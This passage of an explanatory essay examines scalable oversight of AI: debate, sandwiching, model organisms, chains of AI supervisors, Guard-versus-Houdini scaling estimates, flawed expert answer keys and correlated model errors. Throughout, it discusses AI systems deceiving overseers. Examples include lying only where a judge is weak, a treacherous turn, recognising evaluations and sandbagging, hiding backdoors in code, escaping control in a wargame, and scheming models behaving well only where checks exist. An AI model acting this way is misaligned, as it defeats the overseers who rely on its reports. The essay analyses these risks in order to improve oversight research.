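Cotra admitted that sandwiching was not designed to deal with a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Cotra thought milder forms of deception would probably appear first, and that researchers could look for tasks likely to bring them out.

In debate and consultancy experiments, researchers already tell an adviser to argue for a false answer. This makes the test harder than real life in one way, since most advisers are not wrong half the time, but too easy in another, because the adviser cannot choose when to lie.

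Suppose a judge faces 100 questions. On 90 of them, the judge would reject a wrong answer 90% of the time, but on the other 10, only 20% of the time. If researchers assign wrong answers at random, the judge will reject

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

of them, which looks like good protection. A system that wanted to mislead the judge would lie only on the ten questions where the judge is weak, and the judge would reject just 20% of its lies. The system would also be right about everything else, so the judge would have good reason to trust it. Kenton and colleagues let an adviser choose its own answer, but they gave it no reason to look for the judge's weak points.

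Judges in these experiments also know that somebody may be lying to them. In a debate, they know that one of the two answers is false. Staff at a hospital that has used an AI system for a year without trouble have had no such warning.

The lies in these experiments may be unrealistically poor. GPT-4 was unconvincing when Michael and colleagues had it defend wrong answers, but AI systems have become more persuasive since then. They now persuade better than skilled people, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Persuasion is not the same as deception, but a more persuasive system could also be better at deceiving people if it tried.

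A system can learn what fools its judge without intending to deceive. Irving compares this with training a program to play Go against one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. A judge who never improves is like the fixed opponent, and Wen and colleagues found that people judged less accurately after a model had trained on imitations of their verdicts. In the debate experiments described earlier, researchers mostly gave models instructions or picked the best of several drafts, which tests the judge much less severely than long training would.

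Hubinger prefers to study deception by building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal. The researchers know the fault, so they can tell whether an overseer has found it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* predicts that the best evidence that a training method is safe will come from trying it on such models first. When Hubinger wrote it, the misbehaviour that had emerged in ordinary models was easy to recognise, partly because the models wrote down their reasons. He expected later models to hide it better.

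Model organisms make it possible to mark the overseer's answer, but the people who plant a fault may unintentionally choose one they know how to find. The system must also not realise it is being tested. In 2021, Yudkowsky similarly said that a check by harder-to-fool people works only if the system does not anticipate them. Hubinger reports that models are already getting better at recognising evaluations, so this condition is becoming harder to meet.

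The critics' concern here is about the system's motives, but motives can also make a small capability gap more dangerous. An overseer who misses one fault in fifty is fairly safe if faults occur at random, but much less safe if the system can learn which faults they miss. An experiment to test this would train a debater for a long time to persuade non-experts, reward it for choosing when to mislead them, and have experts grade the results. If the non-experts' accuracy stayed stable throughout training, that would be strong evidence for debate. If it fell steadily, the scores from experiments with debaters who were told to lie would be too optimistic.

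### Is it circular to use AI to judge AI?

Most proposals for scalable oversight give the overseer an AI assistant. Julian Michael explains why in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Someone who asks an AI system for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment cannot give useful feedback if they do not understand the science, so they need AI help to judge the report. One objection is that the assistant may be no more trustworthy than the system that wrote the report. An overseer who could tell whether the assistant was reliable might not need it.

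Defenders of debate reply that the overseer does not have to trust either debater. A court expects each side's lawyer to expose the other's weak points, without assuming that either is impartial. Bowman likewise leaves the answer to a human judge in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at Anthropic. Debate avoids the circularity only if the debaters really oppose each other and have different blind spots. Two copies of one model may miss the same mistake, and then neither will point it out to the judge.

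AI companies also use models to help train other models, so today's assistant may affect how well its successor behaves. Irving imagines a case in which this would be safe, where developers send a perfect superintelligent model back in time to supervise its own training. In reality, they have to start with a weaker, less reliable model and hope that each model improves the next.

A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let eₜ be the share of important judgments that model number t gets wrong. Suppose that each new model takes over some multiple k of its supervisor's errors and adds new errors c of its own:

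eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + c.

Suppose the first model is wrong 1% of the time and c is also 1%. If k is 0.5, each model corrects half of the errors it would have inherited, and the error rate levels off at 2%. If k is 1.2, each model makes its supervisor's errors worse, and the error rate reaches about 32% after ten generations. These numbers are invented, and real errors would not follow a rule this simple. But the example shows that using AI to supervise AI can work even when every model in the chain is imperfect, if each model removes more old errors than it adds new ones.

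Irving makes the same distinction without the formula. In one possible future, a model that starts close enough to good behaviour keeps correcting itself as it improves. In another, it starts too far away or the training method pushes it in the wrong direction, and small faults grow into large ones. He thinks the companies' plans could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. Researchers have not yet proved, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that an oversight method stays reliable when a model relies on superhuman intuitions it cannot fully explain, and he would like to see such a proof.

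In 2021, Yudkowsky was more hopeful about an approach that does not depend on what a model tells its overseer. He wanted researchers to find where a model such as GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge and how to make it use that knowledge, instead of rewarding it from outside until its advice looked right. Hubinger now also argues for examining a model's internals. A more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the fact that it is pretending.

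This dispute is partly about the system's motives, because an assistant might side with the system it is checking, and partly about the size of the gap, because errors have more chances to build up over a longer chain of models. Researchers could plant the same fault in both debaters, or in an assistant and the system it reviews, and test whether a human judge does better with their help than without it. They could also estimate k by following errors through several generations of models, each trained with help from the one before. Both experiments need somebody who can recognise the errors, so neither can show directly whether k would stay below 1 once models surpass the best human experts.

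## How will the gaps change as AI systems become more capable?

Both the systems that overseers check and the AI assistants that help check them are improving, but these improvements won't necessarily cancel out. A better assistant may help much more with spotting a drug interaction than with judging a confirmation screen, and a coding system may learn to hide faults faster than its reviewers learn to find them.

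### Putting a number on the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that race. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get around it. Each player has an Elo rating, the system chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

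1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. A Houdini that is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven.

The researchers compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected the game rating to stay flat among models too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line as general rating increased, and level off once models played as well as the game allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. Models showed roughly the expected pattern in a simple counting game, where their ratings levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

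Engels and colleagues then used four games that are closer to real oversight.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
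| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would score by guessing. As the gap widens, the debate rate approaches 50% and the other three rates fall further.

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose a game favours Guards by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. A Guard then has a 50% chance against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, the chance that all succeed is 56%. If the game favours neither side, oversight across the same gap succeeds 9%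 of the time with one stage and 6% with two, so adding stages lowers the chance of success.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems because the models are old, they were told to deceive, and the estimates extend the straight lines without allowing for the upper plateau. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to detect.

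A single rating also doesn't show which gap the Guard faces. Two hospital overseers with the same rating could fail on different changes, one because they don't know about simvastatin and the other because they lose track of the proof. The first may also plateau earlier, since greater intelligence doesn't supply a missing fact. None of the four games tests the volume gap, because the Guard never has to choose which work to leave unchecked.

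### When a better critic helps a weaker judge

Assistants can improve without the overseer benefiting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem, and neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as false. In the comparison, the judge heard only from the proposer.

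The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
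| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. These two differences occurred together, so we can't tell which mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

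In Kenton and colleagues' earlier experiment, debate did little for judges who could see everything. Here a critic helped three such judges, so critics can sometimes narrow a reasoning gap as well as a knowledge gap. They improved mainly by approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones.

A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge's verdicts to train a model, found a case where longer debates did help. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting the first speaker answer the critic kept the verdicts more accurate during training. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference in early tests.

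### When the experts' answers are wrong

Elasky and colleagues could check the judge's verdicts with a program or a stored solution. Sandwiching usually relies on experts for this, and in some fields the experts' answers now contain more mistakes than the model's.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and each had a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. GPT-6 Astra, with web access but no human help, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time.

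For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that had been marked wrong on six sets of physics questions. For the three sets based on existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In the other 148, the question or its official answer was flawed, or the grading program had failed to recognise a right answer. One model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and scored zero because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

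Mathematicians have had similar trouble. Experts wrote and vetted every problem in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as the model improves. Suppose the experts who wrote the key got 6 of 100 answers wrong, and a model gets 40 others wrong. The two disagree on 46 questions, and the model is wrong on 40 of them. If a later model gets only 2 others wrong, they disagree on 8, and the experts are wrong on 6. A non-expert who correctly judged all of the later model's answers would score 94% against the key, while one who shared all the experts' mistakes would score 100%. In the outer loop of sandwiching, researchers might then change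 a sound oversight method to raise its score until it reproduced the experts' errors.

Experts can reduce the problem by reviewing each disagreement, as the physicists did. But this makes them overseers, who must decide whether to accept the work of a system that calculates better than they do. Reviewing disagreements also misses questions where the experts and the model made the same mistake. The review of the 152 cases had this limitation because it covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt.

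Physicists still seem better than AI agents at choosing what to work on. Chandra and colleagues' impression, which is not based on measurements, is that agents asked for new problems focus on details people find uninteresting, and that they are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. This suggests a trade-off for sandwiching, because the tasks on which experts still lead are often ones where they don't fully agree on the right answer.

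### Substitutes for the expert

Sometimes researchers can wait and see what happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing overseers on research projects completed after the model's training cutoff, so the result is known but the model can't have read it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists observable outcomes among the signals that can train a model without a human judging each answer. For example, a hospital could learn from its records whether a software change led to double doses. But some outcomes arrive too late to be useful, and nobody should release a possibly dangerous AI system just to find out whether it is safe.

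Formal checks are faster where they apply. Epoch AI uses Lean to grade attempts at 68 unsolved mathematics problems because checking written proofs by hand takes a lot of work. AI wrote the formal statements of 18 of the problems, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes extending the idea to questions about how AI models behave, by turning each question into a program that anyone can run. To test whether a model deliberately underperforms when it thinks it is being evaluated, the program gives it a set of tasks with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL". Another model rates the replies out of 10, and the program reports whether the label lowered the average by more than 1.5 points. Running the program shows whether the ratings fell, but not whether the rating model was right or whether a more capable model would ignore such an obvious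 label.

Researchers can also plant errors, as Hubinger does with model organisms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a project in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team looks for them with AI help. In a LessWrong post, Ansh describes a harsher test in which the defenders have to use versions of the model that come from the red team and try to defeat the oversight method.

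Planted errors may not resemble the ones a future system would make on its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that AI agents will make some mistakes that people would not. For instance, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test. This is easy to fix once noticed, but a reviewer looking for human mistakes might not think to check for it.

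If people's abilities are no longer far enough below or above a model's for a useful experiment, researchers can use a weaker model as the judge, as Ansh suggests, or stop the judge from reasoning. They can then make the gap as wide as they like, but they still need to know the right answers. A weakened judge can therefore replace the non-expert in sandwiching, but not the expert. A judge that is stopped from reasoning also keeps all the facts it learned in training, so researchers learn little from the experiment about a knowledge gap.

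Specialists who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these judgments to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, it will have picked the ruled-out option a third of the time. If it picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%. In practice, specialists will rule out options in their own field, so their choices will not be random unless the researchers arrange it.

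Ansh proposes looking for subjects that are as hard as the ones that matter most, but where people can check the work. Designing secure cryptography, for example, might be as difficult as AI safety research but have clearer tests of success. Researchers could run sandwiching experiments in cryptography with the same models they plan to use for safety work. But Ansh points out that a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

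### Will assistants leave judgment and volume?

Assistants may close most of the knowledge gap first. This is an inference from what models already know, and none of the cited authors predicts it. Without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, many of which depend on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the literature. An assistant with similar recall in medicine would recognise the danger of combining clarithromycin with simvastatin as soon as it read the hospital's change. The prediction assumes that the assistant honestly volunteers what it knows and that people can confirm it. It does not cover facts that only the overseen system has worked out.

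*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that judgment will remain difficult, partly because overseers have to combine evidence that is not independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten rely on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, that chance could be close to 20%. An assistant can list the papers' shared assumptions, but somebody still has to decide how much each assumption matters. The forecast is that these decisions will get harder as AI produces more research, because a safety assessment may draw on far more papers than people can compare.

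*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) forecasts a growing volume gap. In its economic model, computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking that work depends on human time and experience. Human checking then becomes the main limit on how much AI output anyone can safely use.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work trains fewer of the people it will later need as reviewers. Meanwhile, experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. If the hospital stopped employing junior pharmacists, its judgment gap could widen even if its AI system never improved. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a partial remedy. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how quickly any of this is happening.

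The forecast that the volume gap will grow assumes that AI output will grow faster than assistants speed up human checks. If each year output doubles and assistants cut the time per check by a third, the share of work that the same staff can check falls by a quarter each year. The twenty reviewers in the earlier example would go from checking 3.2% of changes to 1.8% in two years. If assistants halved the time per check each year instead, the share would stay the same.

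### Will the problem move to the assistants?

A company could avoid that arithmetic by letting assistants do most of the checks alone, as Anthropic's Claude Code team has begun to do. The volume gap would shrink or disappear, but the company would then have to find out whether the assistants were reliable. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because a larger share of the work appears to have been checked while mistakes common to both systems go unnoticed.

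There is some evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend. Research cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026) found that using several judges reduces models' tendency to favour their own work but does not remove it.

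Whether an AI assistant misses the same mistakes as the system it reviews can matter more than the assistant's average accuracy. If a coding system makes ten serious mistakes a day and an AI reviewer misses a random 10% of them, an average of one gets through. If the reviewer instead shares the coding system's blind spot for five of the ten and misses 10% of the rest, an average of 5.5 get through. A second reviewer with the same blind spot would catch nearly all of the other mistakes that got through, but none of those five.

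This forecast assumes that the overlap persists, but developers may be able to prevent that. They can use models from different companies. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion improved accuracy only in panels drawn from several models. Developers can also train assistants specifically for oversight, as Steinhardt plans to do. Two models that choose the same wrong option in a test might still find different faults in the same code, so studies of test answers are only indirect evidence about reviewing.

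People may also find it harder to use their assistants well. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic helps when it is better than the judge and the judge can check what it says. Better assistants will meet the first condition more easily, but their objections may be harder for a person to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that some arguments about the safety of superhuman systems may be beyond human understanding. An overseer who can't check an argument has to accept it or ignore it, as the two unsuccessful judges roughly did with their critics.

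How soon this happens will probably vary by task. To check an assistant's claim that the hospital's new code repeats a dose when the network fails, the overseer can disconnect a test tablet and watch. To check a claim that tired nurses will ignore a confirmation screen, the hospital can run a trial. The overseer may have no comparable test for a claim that a hundred safety studies together justify releasing a new AI system. Developers could get an early warning by planting faults in each of these kinds of work and recording, for every new generation of models, how many the coding system and its reviewer both miss.
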